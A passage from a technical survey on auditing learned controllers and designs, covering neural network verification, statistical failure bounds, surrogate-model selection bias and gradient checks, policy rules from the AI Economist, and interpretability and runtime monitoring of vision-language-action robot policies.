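The counterexample in toy Pong did not occur in the original network, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they can't know whether the network has others. After the repairs, they proved that the tree never loses, but they proved nothing about the network. If a team verifies the tree and then installs the network because it scores slightly better, the proof doesn't cover the installed controller.

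To carry a proof over to the original, the auditor has to know how far apart the two controllers can be in every state the proof covers. Suppose a network controls the temperature plant, and its action is within 0.1 of $-x$ for all deviations between −1 and 1. Then

$$|x'|\le 0.2\,|x|+0.1,$$

so the deviation never leaves that range and ends up within about 0.125 of the target. This is weaker than the guarantee for $u=-x$, but it does apply to the network. A high average agreement on recorded states wouldn't be enough.

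Finding such a bound means verifying the network after all, which in 2018 was often too slow. To compare their tree with a neural network for Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, a leading neural network verifier at the time, on the network. It took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the five states, and had not finished after an hour at the fifth. Verifiers have since improved greatly, so the comparison is now of historical interest.

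### Verifying the neural network directly

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of the best current tools works. The auditor writes the property as $F(x)>0$ for every state $x$ in a box. $F$ can combine the controller, the plant and a Lyapunov function, any of which may be neural networks. The tool bounds each nonlinear step with straight lines above and below it, and combines these into a linear lower bound on $F$. If the bound is positive throughout the box, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where straight lines fit better, and repeats the process on each.

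For example, let $F(x)=\max(0,x)-0.5x+0.1$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.1. Using 0 as the lower line for $\max(0,x)$ gives $F(x)\ge -0.5x+0.1$, which guarantees only that $F$ is at least −0.4. After a cut at $x=0$, each half has an exact formula, and both formulas show that $F$ is at least 0.1. The tool could also have avoided the cut by using the lower line $0.5x$, which gives the same bound of 0.1.

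A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once. The tool also searches for a counterexample before and during this process. It reports the property as proved, false or, if time runs out, unknown.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such tools. The table gives results for benchmarks that involve control.

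| What the tools had to decide | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Tools that solved them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether aircraft collision-avoidance networks (300 neurons, 5 inputs) give the required advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| Whether an aircraft-taxiing network stays within a margin of a piecewise linear copy | 60 | 59 | 1 | 9 |
| Whether safety certificates hold over a whole bounded state space | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
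| Whether Lyapunov conditions hold for a quadrotor controller | 80 | 68 | 12 | 2 |

The collision-avoidance problems come from the original work on Reluplex. At the time, solving each one took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve every one within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties being checked concern only the network's advice, so the results don't prove that the aircraft stay apart.

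The taxiing benchmark provides a bound on the difference between a network and its readable copy, which is needed to transfer a proof from the copy to the network. The controller works from camera images, so the benchmark connects it to a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The bound therefore holds only for images that this generator can produce.

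In the quadrotor benchmark, the plant is also a small neural network, fitted to the quadrotor's equations. The 68 proofs are about this learned system model. To apply them to the quadrotor, the auditor would also need a bound on the model's error.

If a small neural controller is the one going into service, then, it is worth verifying directly. A readable copy still helps with repairs, since Bastani and colleagues could see which rule in their tree was wrong and add another above it.

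### Where these proofs reach their limits

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) study Lyapunov functions that are neural networks made of linear pieces. They prove that checking such a function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and none is expected. Their tool handles each linear piece separately and uses the plant's exact equations, provided these are smooth and the target is the only equilibrium. They report that cutting the whole state space into boxes often takes too much computation for complex systems with many state variables. The safety-certificate tasks in the competition have two to six state variables, while a copy of the legged-robot policy in the faulty-sensor experiment had 57 inputs.

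A failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that the controller is unstable. Yarbrough and colleagues give the example

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. This system always returns to zero, but no polynomial Lyapunov function exists for it, so the sum-of-squares method would fail. A small neural network can also be a bad candidate. One with eight neurons divided the state space into 16 regions and violated the conditions in ten of them. The auditor then has to train a better candidate, for which the tool returns the violating states as new training data.

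States very close to the target are also hard to check, because $V$ and its rate of change are both almost zero there and rounding errors can determine the result. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance in their simplified example, so they don't prove convergence all the way to the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does prove this for a controller that levitates an iron ball. A solver checks the Lyapunov conditions over the wider region, and an analysis of the linearised motion covers a small neighbourhood of the target.

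The verifier may also be wrong. On the competition's main benchmarks, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. An early prototype did so 955 times, the fourth-place tool 94 times, and the overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, once in over 3,000 problems. The winner's error was on a benchmark that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

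Rounding can even make two opposite answers acceptable. On 50 cruise-control problems, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while two other tools refuted 17. At least one property was therefore both proved and refuted, yet none of the three tools was penalized. The likely reason is a rule that accepts a counterexample if it misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, but doesn't treat it as evidence against another tool's proof. An auditor should build a margin larger than 0.0001 into the property and run a second tool that works differently. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

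### A bound on the probability of failure

When no usable plant model exists, or the controller is too large for a solver, a statistical guarantee may still be possible. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a method that trains a controller and bounds its failure probability from the same data. The data are $N$ recorded conditions, such as starting states with a series of gusts. The method works as follows:

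1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set $T$.
2. Test the controller on every recorded condition that is not in $T$.
3. If it meets the requirement in all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the condition with the worst violation to $T$, retrain the controller on $T$, and go back to step 2.

If the controller needed only a few conditions to learn to handle all the others, it will probably handle new ones too. With $k$ the final number of conditions in $T$, the failure probability is below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ solves

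$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k}\frac{\binom{N-j}{k}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}}=\frac{N}{\delta}\binom{N}{k}.$$

For 1,000 recorded conditions and 99% confidence, the bound is about 2.5% if the method stops with 10 conditions in $T$, and about 8% if it stops with 50. Raising the confidence increases the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on $\delta$ only through its logarithm.

The usual alternative is to hold back some of the data for testing, which leaves less for training. Paccagnan and colleagues compared the approaches on a simpler task, predicting the region where an oscillator will be after a certain time. From 2,000 samples, their method gave an average bound of 3.4% on the chance of the oscillator ending outside the region, at 99% confidence. For an equivalent guarantee, its region was typically 11% to 12% smaller than those from two methods that hold data back.

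The theorem holds for any shape of distribution and any type of controller, but it assumes that the recorded conditions are independent draws from one distribution and that future conditions come from the same one. The method also has to try each new controller on conditions recorded earlier. This usually requires a simulator, and the bound then applies to the simulated plant. The bound covers only runs of the length tested.

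Even if all these assumptions hold, a controller with a failure probability below 2.5% can still have a fault like the one in toy Pong, if the ball seldom starts near the edge. The solver's proof rules out that fault however rare it is, but only if the ball and paddle move exactly as modeled. Pick-to-Learn also has to control the training, so it can't certify a controller that already exists. For such a controller, the auditor can get a similar guarantee from fresh random runs, using the calculation in the previous section.

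## Auditing designs and controllers optimised through a learned model

An auditor who proves something about a learned system model, or measures a failure rate on one, still has to show that the model accurately represents the real system. This is harder when an optimiser has used the model to choose a design or controller, because keeping the candidates with the best predicted performance favours those whose performance the model overestimates.

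Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the model overrates the design with the highest prediction by about $3.2\sigma$, compared with $1.5\sigma$ for ten designs. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this overestimate the selection tax. They prove that for $N$ designs it is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ on average, provided the errors average zero and very large errors are rare enough.

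An optimiser can still choose a bad design when the model has a high $R^2$. Suppose the true performance of 1,000 designs is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model predicts every design exactly except the worst, which it rates at 1.1. The model's $R^2$ is 0.986, but the optimiser picks the worst design.

The model's errors also tend to grow for designs far from its training data, where optimisers often search. *Diversity By Design* (2025) describes how a model may overestimate the quality of designs unlike those it was trained on, and how an optimiser that follows the model's gradient can exploit this. In aerodynamics, *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2025) warns that small prediction errors in the thin layer of air next to a surface can lead an optimiser to physically meaningless shapes.

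An average test error can hide large errors on the designs an optimiser chooses. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) tests two airflow models by leaving out one of 37 vehicle shapes at a time. For 33 of the shapes, the remaining data lie on both sides of the missing one, and neither model's error exceeds 5.59%. The other four are at the ends of their range, so the models have to extrapolate. An average over all 37 would mostly reflect the 33 easier cases, even if the shape predicted to perform best were at one end.

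Ma and Zhao recommend testing the model the way the optimiser uses it. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, selects the one the model rates highest, and runs the full simulation or experiment only on that one. After about 300 rounds without a serious overestimate, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 1% of selections. The result applies only to that model and that kind of pool, so the auditor has to repeat the test if the model is retrained. If the optimiser follows gradients instead of choosing from a pool, the auditor can start it from many designs and simulate each final design.

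A model's error rate on random candidates can be very different from its error rate on the candidates it is used to choose. Ma and Zhao fitted two linear models in the same way, and the models seriously overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When they used each model to choose the best of 1,000 candidates, the first never seriously overrated the chosen candidate and the second always did. In another search, a model trained only on the worse half of the candidates predicted a score of 0.43 for the chosen candidate, which actually scored 0.34. Ma and Zhao ran these tests on choosing settings and architectures for machine-learning models because they could compute every true score. The percentages may be quite different for engineering designs, but the method of testing should carry over.

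### Accurate values and wrong slopes

Many optimisers use the model's derivatives as well as its predictions. For a controller, the important derivative is the action gradient, the derivative of the control objective with respect to the action. A model can predict the objective almost perfectly and still get this gradient wrong.

Suppose the true cost of an action $a$ is $(a-0.5)^2$, and the model's prediction is

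$$\hat J(a)=(a-0.5)^2+0.01\sin(10{,}000\,a).$$

If a learned model predicts the true cost of an action $a$ plus an extra term, $0.01\sin(10{,}000\,a)$, the term changes the prediction by at most 0.01. But its derivative is $100\cos(10{,}000\,a)$, so it can change the slope by up to 100. At $a=0$, the true slope is −1 and the model's slope is 99, so an optimiser that follows the model's slope to reduce the cost decreases $a$ when it should increase it. For actions between 0 and 1, the predicted and true costs have a correlation above 0.99, but their slopes have a correlation below 0.01.

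Slopes can also be wrong because the data don't show what the action does. In the temperature plant $x'=1.2x+u$ with the controller $u=-x$, every recorded step satisfies both $x'=0.2x$ and $x'=-0.2u$, so the model $x'=-0.2u$ fits the recording perfectly. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is −0.2, but the true derivative is 1, so an optimiser that used this model to cool the plant would turn up the heating. Adding small random changes to the actions during recording would reveal the error.

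### Checking the action gradient

Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, check the action gradient before using it to build a controller. Their plants are fluid flows, which a slow and accurate solver simulates from the governing equations. For a state that played no part in fitting the model, they run the solver twice for each component of the action, once with that component slightly higher and once slightly lower:

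$$g_i=\frac{J_i^{+}-J_i^{-}}{2\epsilon}.$$

$J_i^{+}$ and $J_i^{-}$ are the control objective in the runs with component $i$ raised and lowered by $\epsilon$. The objective here is a cost, added up over $H$ control steps. They compare these values with the model's own derivatives, and accept the model only if it meets three thresholds:

- The correlation between the two sets of gradients, over all states and action components together, is at least 0.70.
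- The two gradients have the same sign in at least 70% of cases.
- The correlation across states, computed separately for each actuator, has a median of at least 0.50.

Separate correlations for each actuator are necessary because one actuator may always have a much larger effect than the others. A model that captures only this difference can have a fairly high overall correlation without capturing how any actuator's effect changes with the state.

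The thresholds ignore the gradient's length because a sufficiently small step in roughly the right direction still lowers the cost. If the angle between the model's gradient and the true one is $\theta$, the decrease guaranteed by the usual bound is $\cos^2\theta$ times that for the true gradient, or about half for a cosine of 0.70. This bound applies to one action in one state, and no theorem connects the thresholds to how well the finished controller performs. Kong and Fresca fixed the thresholds before running the comparisons, and moderate changes to any of them would not have altered the decisions.

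If the model passes, they use its gradient to fit a simple, readable feedback law, such as a linear map from measured forces to actions. If it fails, they either replace the model and test again on new states, or fit the law to the solver's gradients. They then train a neural policy to reproduce the law, and improve it by differentiating through the model. The training loss is

$$\mathbb E\left[\hat J_H(\pi)+\frac{\lambda_a}{H}\sum_k\lVert \mathbf a_k\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_k\bigl\lVert \pi(\mathbf o_k)-\mathbf a_{\text{law}}(\mathbf o_k)\bigr\rVert^2\right],$$

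where $\hat J_H$ is the model's predicted cost, $\mathbf o_k$ the observation at step $k$ and $\mathbf a_k=\pi(\mathbf o_k)$ the policy's action. The second term discourages large actions. The third, which they call the anchor penalty, keeps the policy close to the law, so the optimiser has less freedom to move into regions where the model's gradient is wrong.

### What happened in four flows

The table compares their controllers with ones trained directly in the solver by standard reinforcement learning. The three numbers for the gradient check are in the order of the thresholds above. For the first three flows, the table gives the reduction in the cost function compared with no control. For the last, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional model of chaos, it gives the cost itself, so lower is better.

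| Flow and actions | Gradient check | Kong and Fresca | Standard training | Solver steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake of a cylinder; its rotation | 0.996, 1.00, not used: pass | 3.83% | 0.21% | 3.0 to 4.4 times fewer |
| Wake of three cylinders; their rotations | First model 0.459, 0.61, 0.51: fail. Second model 0.936, 0.94, 0.64: pass | 17.10% | 17.57% | 24 times fewer |
| Forced turbulence; four forces | 0.53, 0.55, −0.34: fail | 82.01% | 30.63% | 6.9 times fewer |
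| Chaotic equation, first setting; eight forces | 0.979, 0.95, 0.89: pass | 361.58 | 409.56 | 108 times fewer |
| Chaotic equation, second setting | Not repeated before use | 74.92 | 71.93 | 156 times fewer |

The three cylinders give the clearest evidence for the check. The first model used only the forces on the cylinders and their rotation rates, which don't describe the surrounding flow that determines how the forces respond to a rotation. Its predictions of the cost correlated with the true values at 0.9996, but its action gradients correlated at only 0.459. A second model, which used the whole flow field, passed the check. Kong and Fresca fitted the same kind of law to each model's gradient and tried both in the solver. The law from the rejected model raised the cost by 18.04%, and the law from the accepted model lowered it by 16.04%.

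An accurate gradient wasn't enough for the single cylinder. Vortices break away from its two sides in turn, and the readable law sets the rotation from the phase $\varphi$ of this cycle:

$$a=0.2\cos(\varphi-164^\circ).$$

This law gave the 3.83% reduction. Kong and Fresca also trained a neural policy through the same model, whose gradient correlation was 0.996, but they didn't use the penalty or start from the law. This policy's cost was 0.52% higher than with no control, even though they kept the best of eight training iterations for each run. The optimiser had moved to policies that rotated the cylinder at the wrong phases. A policy that started from the law, with a penalty that gradually fell to zero, reduced the cost by 3.33%. The two policies differed in both starting point and penalty, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. The test with three cylinders isolates the penalty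 better. Keeping the penalty throughout training gave a 17.10% reduction, and letting it fall to zero gave 9.18%.

In the turbulence, the readable law shows how the controller gets its large reduction. A fixed force drives the flow, and one of the four actions strengthens or weakens that force. The law is a constant action that opposes the force, and the neural policy has to stay within five degrees of the law's direction. The controller therefore works mainly by weakening the force that drives the flow. This is a legitimate solution to the problem as stated, but an engineer who wanted to calm a flow without reducing the power supplied to it would need a different objective.

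This example also shows that a model can fail a check and still be useful. At all 20 tested states, following the rejected model's gradient for a small enough step would have lowered the true cost. The model captured the gradient's main direction but not how the gradient varied from state to state.

The chaotic equation shows why it matters where the gradients are checked. At its second setting, Kong and Fresca fitted new gradient models, which passed the check around a fixed reference action. Around the actions that the resulting controllers used, however, the correlations were 0.049 and −0.018, and the controllers had about 6.5 times the cost of those from standard training. An auditor should therefore repeat the check after building the controller, at the states and actions it reaches.

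The controller in the table's last row came from the first setting. It also failed a check around its own actions, with a correlation of −0.005, but it performed well once a filter removed noise from its sensor readings. Kong and Fresca could not fully explain why. Contrary to their original plan, they had also changed one of the controller's settings after seeing results on other test fields.

The comparisons with standard training are less certain than they appear in the table, and only the turbulence result is clearly better. For the single cylinder, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −6.1 to 13.4 percentage points, because one of the three standard training runs went badly. Repeating the whole procedure for this cylinder also gave laws with different phases (143.5°, 164.3° and 146.0°), which changes the result by up to about one percentage point.

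The savings also depend on what the comparison includes. For the three cylinders, counting the runs used to choose the law's strength lowers the factor from 24 to 12. The turbulence figure leaves out the data used to fit the model. The factor of 156 leaves out building the controller at the first setting, and including it lowers the factor to about 64. Both figures for the chaotic equation also compare against the published training budget of 9.99 million steps, which may be more than standard training needs.

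Gradient checks are practical when there are few actions and a short horizon. For $S$ states, $m$ action components and $H$ steps, they take $2SmH$ solver steps. Checking the three cylinders needed only one step per run, while checking the chaotic equation, with 56 states, eight actions and 50 steps, needed 44,800 solver steps in total.

### Finding what a design's gain rests on

The model's derivatives with respect to a finished design's dimensions matter in the same way as its derivatives with respect to a controller's actions. Explanation methods can show which dimensions the predicted gain depends on. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) cites applications to aerofoils and to an aircraft with distributed electric propulsion.

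Suppose an optimiser changes an aerofoil's thickness and camber (its curvature), and the model predicts that the ratio of lift to drag will rise from 60 to 72. The auditor can undo each change separately, in the model and in a more accurate simulation:

| Thickness | Camber | Model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 60 | 60 |
| New | Old | 62 | 62 |
| Old | New | 63 | 63 |
| New | New | 72 | 65 |

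The Shapley values average each change's effect over the two orders of making the changes. They divide the predicted gain of 12 points into 5.5 for thickness and 6.5 for camber, while the simulated gain of 5 divides into 2 and 3. The model is right about each change alone but overestimates the gain from combining them by 7 points, and the optimiser exploited that error. Simulating only the final design would have revealed the shortfall, but not that it came from the combination.

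Partial dependence gives a broader view. It sets one variable to a value $z$ in every design in the data and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\bigl(z,\,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr),$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ are the other variables of design $i$. Plotting this against $z$ shows the variable's average effect, but that may not be its effect on the chosen design. If thickening improves half of the designs by 3 and worsens the other half by 3, the curve is flat. The auditor should also plot the prediction for the chosen design alone as the variable changes.

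Sensitivity analysis measures how much the performance changes when the design or its operating conditions vary. At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero, so a method that uses only slopes would predict no loss from small manufacturing errors, because the loss comes from the curvature. Let $d$ be the error in thickness in millimetres, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mm. If design A has a predicted ratio of $72-8d^2$ and design B has $70-d^2$, they will average 64 and 69 in production. B is therefore the better choice, although A has the higher predicted ratio when the thickness is exact.

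The auditor can calculate such averages by sampling many manufacturing errors and running the model on each. This is safer than using the model's derivatives. In the sine example, the model's curvature could be wrong by a million, but an average of its predictions would be wrong by at most 0.01. The same method works for variation in airspeed or load if the model is accurate over that range.

*ShapeBench* (2026) used NeuralFoil, a neural network, to optimise aerofoils for low drag over several operating conditions, then recalculated the results with XFOIL, an established airflow program. The two sets of results agreed to within 0.50% for the best four of the five optimisation methods, and both ranked all five in the same order. Because XFOIL is a simplified simulation, this agreement mainly shows that the optimisers hadn't exploited the network's errors.

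*Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) measured its models' accuracy along the path the optimiser took, which is much more useful than accuracy on random shapes. A model trained on 500 shapes from a generative network had an $R^2$ of about 0.96 along that path. Training on 500 random shapes helped much less because many of them were physically unrealistic.

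These comparisons tested the total gain, so they don't show whether the model attributes it to the right variables. To check that, the auditor can use Kong and Fresca's method to compare the model's slopes at the design with differences between pairs of simulations. A transonic wing in *ShapeBench* has 38 design variables, so this would take 76 simulations. If that is too many, the auditor can test only the variables with the largest attributions and a few others.

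Explanations of a learned model can also help tune a conventional controller. Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025), in *ExAMPC*, study a driving controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem. They train models on data from a detailed vehicle simulator to predict measures of the controller's performance, such as how long each calculation takes, and use Shapley values and short formulas to explain the predictions. For racing, they use data from a single lap of 2 minutes and 40 seconds, which they consider sufficient for such a narrow range of operation. An explanation from that lap may not apply to a different track, but this is easy to test in the simulator by changing a variable and rerunning the controller.

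When simulations require too much computation, the auditor can still compare several models. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares Shapley values across 120 pairs of models and shows where they agree. Disagreement is a good reason to run a simulation, but models that agree can share an error, as refitted copies of a controller can. For this reason, Kong and Fresca chose solver measurements over comparisons between models.

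### When no new measurements are possible

In offline design optimisation, the engineer has a fixed set of measured designs and cannot test any others during the search. According to *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, 2025), a main risk is that the search exploits the learned model's errors, a problem the paper calls objective hacking.

An early remedy was to make the model pessimistic. Conservative objective models, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, minimise

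$$\text{prediction error on the data}+\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl[\hat f(x_{\text{opt}})\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\hat f(x_{\text{data}})\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $x_{\text{opt}}$ are designs that an optimiser reaches by following the model's gradient. The second term lowers the predictions for those designs relative to the measured ones. If $\alpha$ is too small, the optimiser can still exploit the model, and if it is too large, the optimiser hardly moves away from the data.

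In 2022, Trabucco and colleagues published Design-Bench, a collection of test problems that include designing DNA sequences, superconducting materials and robot bodies. It made methods easier to compare, but for some problems, including the superconductors, another learned model computes the final score, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the material would work.

Kim divides later methods into those that improve the predictive model and those that use a generative model to propose promising designs. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) treats the problem as ranking, which makes sense because optimisation depends only on which design is better. Ma and Zhao prove that the design a model chooses from any pool is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in that pool exactly when the model never ranks a worse design above a better one whose true value differs by more than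 $\varepsilon$.

A final test is still necessary. Ma and Zhao trained two models with the same conservative method. One broke its intended guarantee in 30% of selections from 100 candidates, while the other had no such problem. An auditor with only the old data can't tell which kind of model they have, so they should treat the claim as a prediction until someone builds or simulates the design.

### Readable rules for public policy

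The same problems arise when the learned model is of an economy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, in a framework called the AI Economist, to learn rules for responding to COVID-19 in the United States. The rules set the strictness of each state's restrictions, on a ten-level scale, and the size of direct federal payments to people. The objective was a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index.

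The plant was a simulator fitted to data from 2020. It models the transmission rate in each state as a linear function of how strict the restrictions were 29 days earlier, and unemployment as a function of past changes in the restrictions. Given the real restrictions for early 2021, the simulator accounted for 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% in deaths.

They kept the learned rule readable by giving it the form

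$$P(\text{level } j)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_k o_k W_{kj}+b_j\Bigr),$$

where $o_k$ are inputs such as the number of infections, $W_{kj}$ are weights shared by all the states, $b_j$ is a state's own preference for level $j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights favour stricter levels when more people are susceptible or infected, and looser ones when more have recovered or had a vaccine.

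They also strongly favour looser restrictions as time passes. Trott and colleagues point out that the date may be less meaningful than the state of the epidemic, and suggest making the rule rely less on the date. The date looks like a shortcut, so if a new variant arrived late, the rule might relax restrictions just as infections rose. An auditor could test this by shifting the date while keeping the other inputs fixed, then simulating a late wave.

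Individual weights can be misleading. In the simulator, the susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated always add up to the state's population. For any level, the weights on these four groups can all change by the same amount without affecting any decision, as long as $b_j$ changes to compensate. It is better to ask what happens when 1% of the population moves from susceptible to infected, because the answer depends on the difference between two weights, which such a change leaves the same. The published weights are also averages over ten training runs, so an auditor should check whether the runs agree.

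In the simulator, the learned rules imposed stricter early restrictions than the real policies and relaxed them sooner. They led to fewer deaths and higher average unemployment, and raised the federal objective by 4.7%. To test how much these results depended on simulator error, Trott and colleagues ran both the learned rules and the real policies under a grid of changes to how strongly unemployment and transmission respond to restrictions. The learned rules kept their advantage in most combinations but lost it when the changes were large.

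This is a sensible test because it changes the simulator's action gradients, which the historical data determine poorly. The 2020 data came from restrictions that governments chose, and Trott and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a spurious correlation between restrictions and outcomes. But the test changes only the strength of the two responses. In every altered simulator, infections still don't cross state borders, there is only one variant, and people comply as well after a year of restrictions as at the start. A stronger test would change these assumptions too, for example by making restrictions less effective the longer they last. Trott and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and do not endorse using the learned rules for real decisions.

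## Auditing robot policies that act from images and language

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs commands for a robot. Engineers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing tasks, usually controlled by a person. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. OpenVLA produces its commands one token at a time, as a chatbot produces words. $\pi_{0.5}$ passes its internal state to a second network, which generates a smooth sequence of movements.

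A decision tree or formula can't simply copy such a policy. OpenVLA's image alone is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. A tree could test whether one of them is above a threshold, but the same pixel may show a mug in one frame and the table in the next. A tree over named variables, such as the mug's position, would be easier to read. But no agreed list of such variables exists, so the auditor would have to choose one and build a separate vision system to measure them. If a shadow causes the failures and the list has no entry for shadows, the copy can't reveal the problem. (Some agents compute named concepts before they act, but designers have to train them that way.)

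Auditors can still study a VLA's internal activations, the demonstrations it learned from, and its actions as it runs.

### Changing features inside the network

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that goes with something recognisable, such as slow movement. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, look for features in the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

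$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i .$$

Only the weights $f_i(x)$, not the vectors $w_i$, depend on the input. Each vector makes some output words more likely, so a vector that favours words like "slow" may represent slowness. Researchers test this by setting the weights of 10 or 20 such vectors to a fixed value in the original policy, rather than a copy, while it runs.

They tried this with OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, with ten runs per task. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from negligible to large across settings. On a real UR5 arm, they used a related model, $\pi_0$-FAST, after training it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed. The "low" vectors gave the lowest paths in ten runs and the "slow" vectors gave the smallest movements, but the "high" and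 "fast" vectors gave results similar to no intervention. Random vectors also changed little, and adding words to the prompt had a weaker effect than the vectors that worked. In the speed test, the unaltered policy drove the arm while the altered versions only predicted actions, so the test doesn't show how the altered versions would behave if they controlled the arm.

Buurmeijer and colleagues start from a behaviour they want to change. They average a layer's activations into one vector $x$ and fit a linear probe, $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$, that predicts the behaviour. If the prediction exceeds an upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, they add the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

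$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if $W=(3,4)$, with a predicted lift of 0.15 metres and a limit of 0.10 metres, then $u=(-0.006,-0.008)$. The probe's prediction falls by exactly 0.05 metres, but the robot's actual lift may not fall by that amount.

The table shows how often $\pi_{0.5}$ behaved as preferred. The wine bottle is simulated and the other tasks used a real arm.

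| Preferred behaviour | Runs | Unaltered | Prompt | Fixed vectors (Häon and colleagues) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 100 | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 50 | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 50 | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 50 | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

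These are large effects, although 50 good choices out of 50 are still consistent with a true error rate of nearly 6%. In the last two tasks, the robot only had to handle the object it chose, not finish the job. Clipping the commands also worked well for limiting how high the arm lifts an object, so engineers didn't need to change the activations for that.

Neither study predicted a failure. An auditor can use these methods to test an explanation, for example by strengthening a robot's "slow" feature and checking whether it spills less coffee. But altering a feature may produce activations that never occur in normal operation. The test then shows that the feature can change the behaviour, but not that it caused a particular logged failure.

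Failing to find a feature is even weaker evidence about whether the policy uses it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a finding by Grant and colleagues, from a study of five VLAs, that averaging activations over all tokens destroys information needed for actions. A policy may therefore rely on information that a probe of averaged activations can't detect.

### Tracing failures to demonstrations

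A policy that imitates people may fail because some of them demonstrated the task badly. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, traces successes and failures to demonstrations with influence functions. These estimate how a policy would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. If $J$ is the policy's expected return, $\ell(z)$ the training loss on demonstration $z$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, the standard formula for the influence of $z$ on the return is

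$$I(z)=-\nabla J^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z).$$

Suppose four people demonstrate how to control the temperature plant $x'=1.2x+u$ using actions $u=-kx$. Three use a gain $k$ of 1 and one uses 0.2. A policy fitted by least squares gets the average gain, 0.8, and reduces a deviation of 1 to 0.4. If the return is $-(x')^2$ and the loss is half the squared error in the gain, the weak demonstration has an influence of −0.48 on the return and each of the others has +0.16. Removing the weak demonstration and refitting raises the gain to 1 and halves the remaining deviation.

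For a large network, $H$ is too big to compute exactly, so the scores are approximate. An auditor should confirm an important score by retraining the policy without that demonstration. Agia uses the scores to choose which demonstrations to keep, in simulated tasks and on a real Franka arm. Most of the policies are diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise, but one experiment uses the VLA $\pi_0$. In another, Agia looks for spurious correlations in the demonstrations, which an imitating policy learns as shortcuts.

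This method explains failures only after they happen, because the auditor needs runs with known outcomes. It also can't identify missing demonstrations. If a robot drops wet mugs because every mug in the training data was dry, each demonstration may look harmless.

### Watching for inconsistent actions and stalled progress

Agia also describes Sentinel, a runtime monitor that needs no examples of failure. One part, STAC, checks whether the policy's successive plans agree. Many robot policies predict several future actions at once, carry out the first few, and then predict again, so consecutive predictions overlap. If one prediction has the gripper moving left at step 9 and the next has it moving right at the same step, the policy may be about to behave erratically. STAC measures how much the predictions differ where they overlap and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

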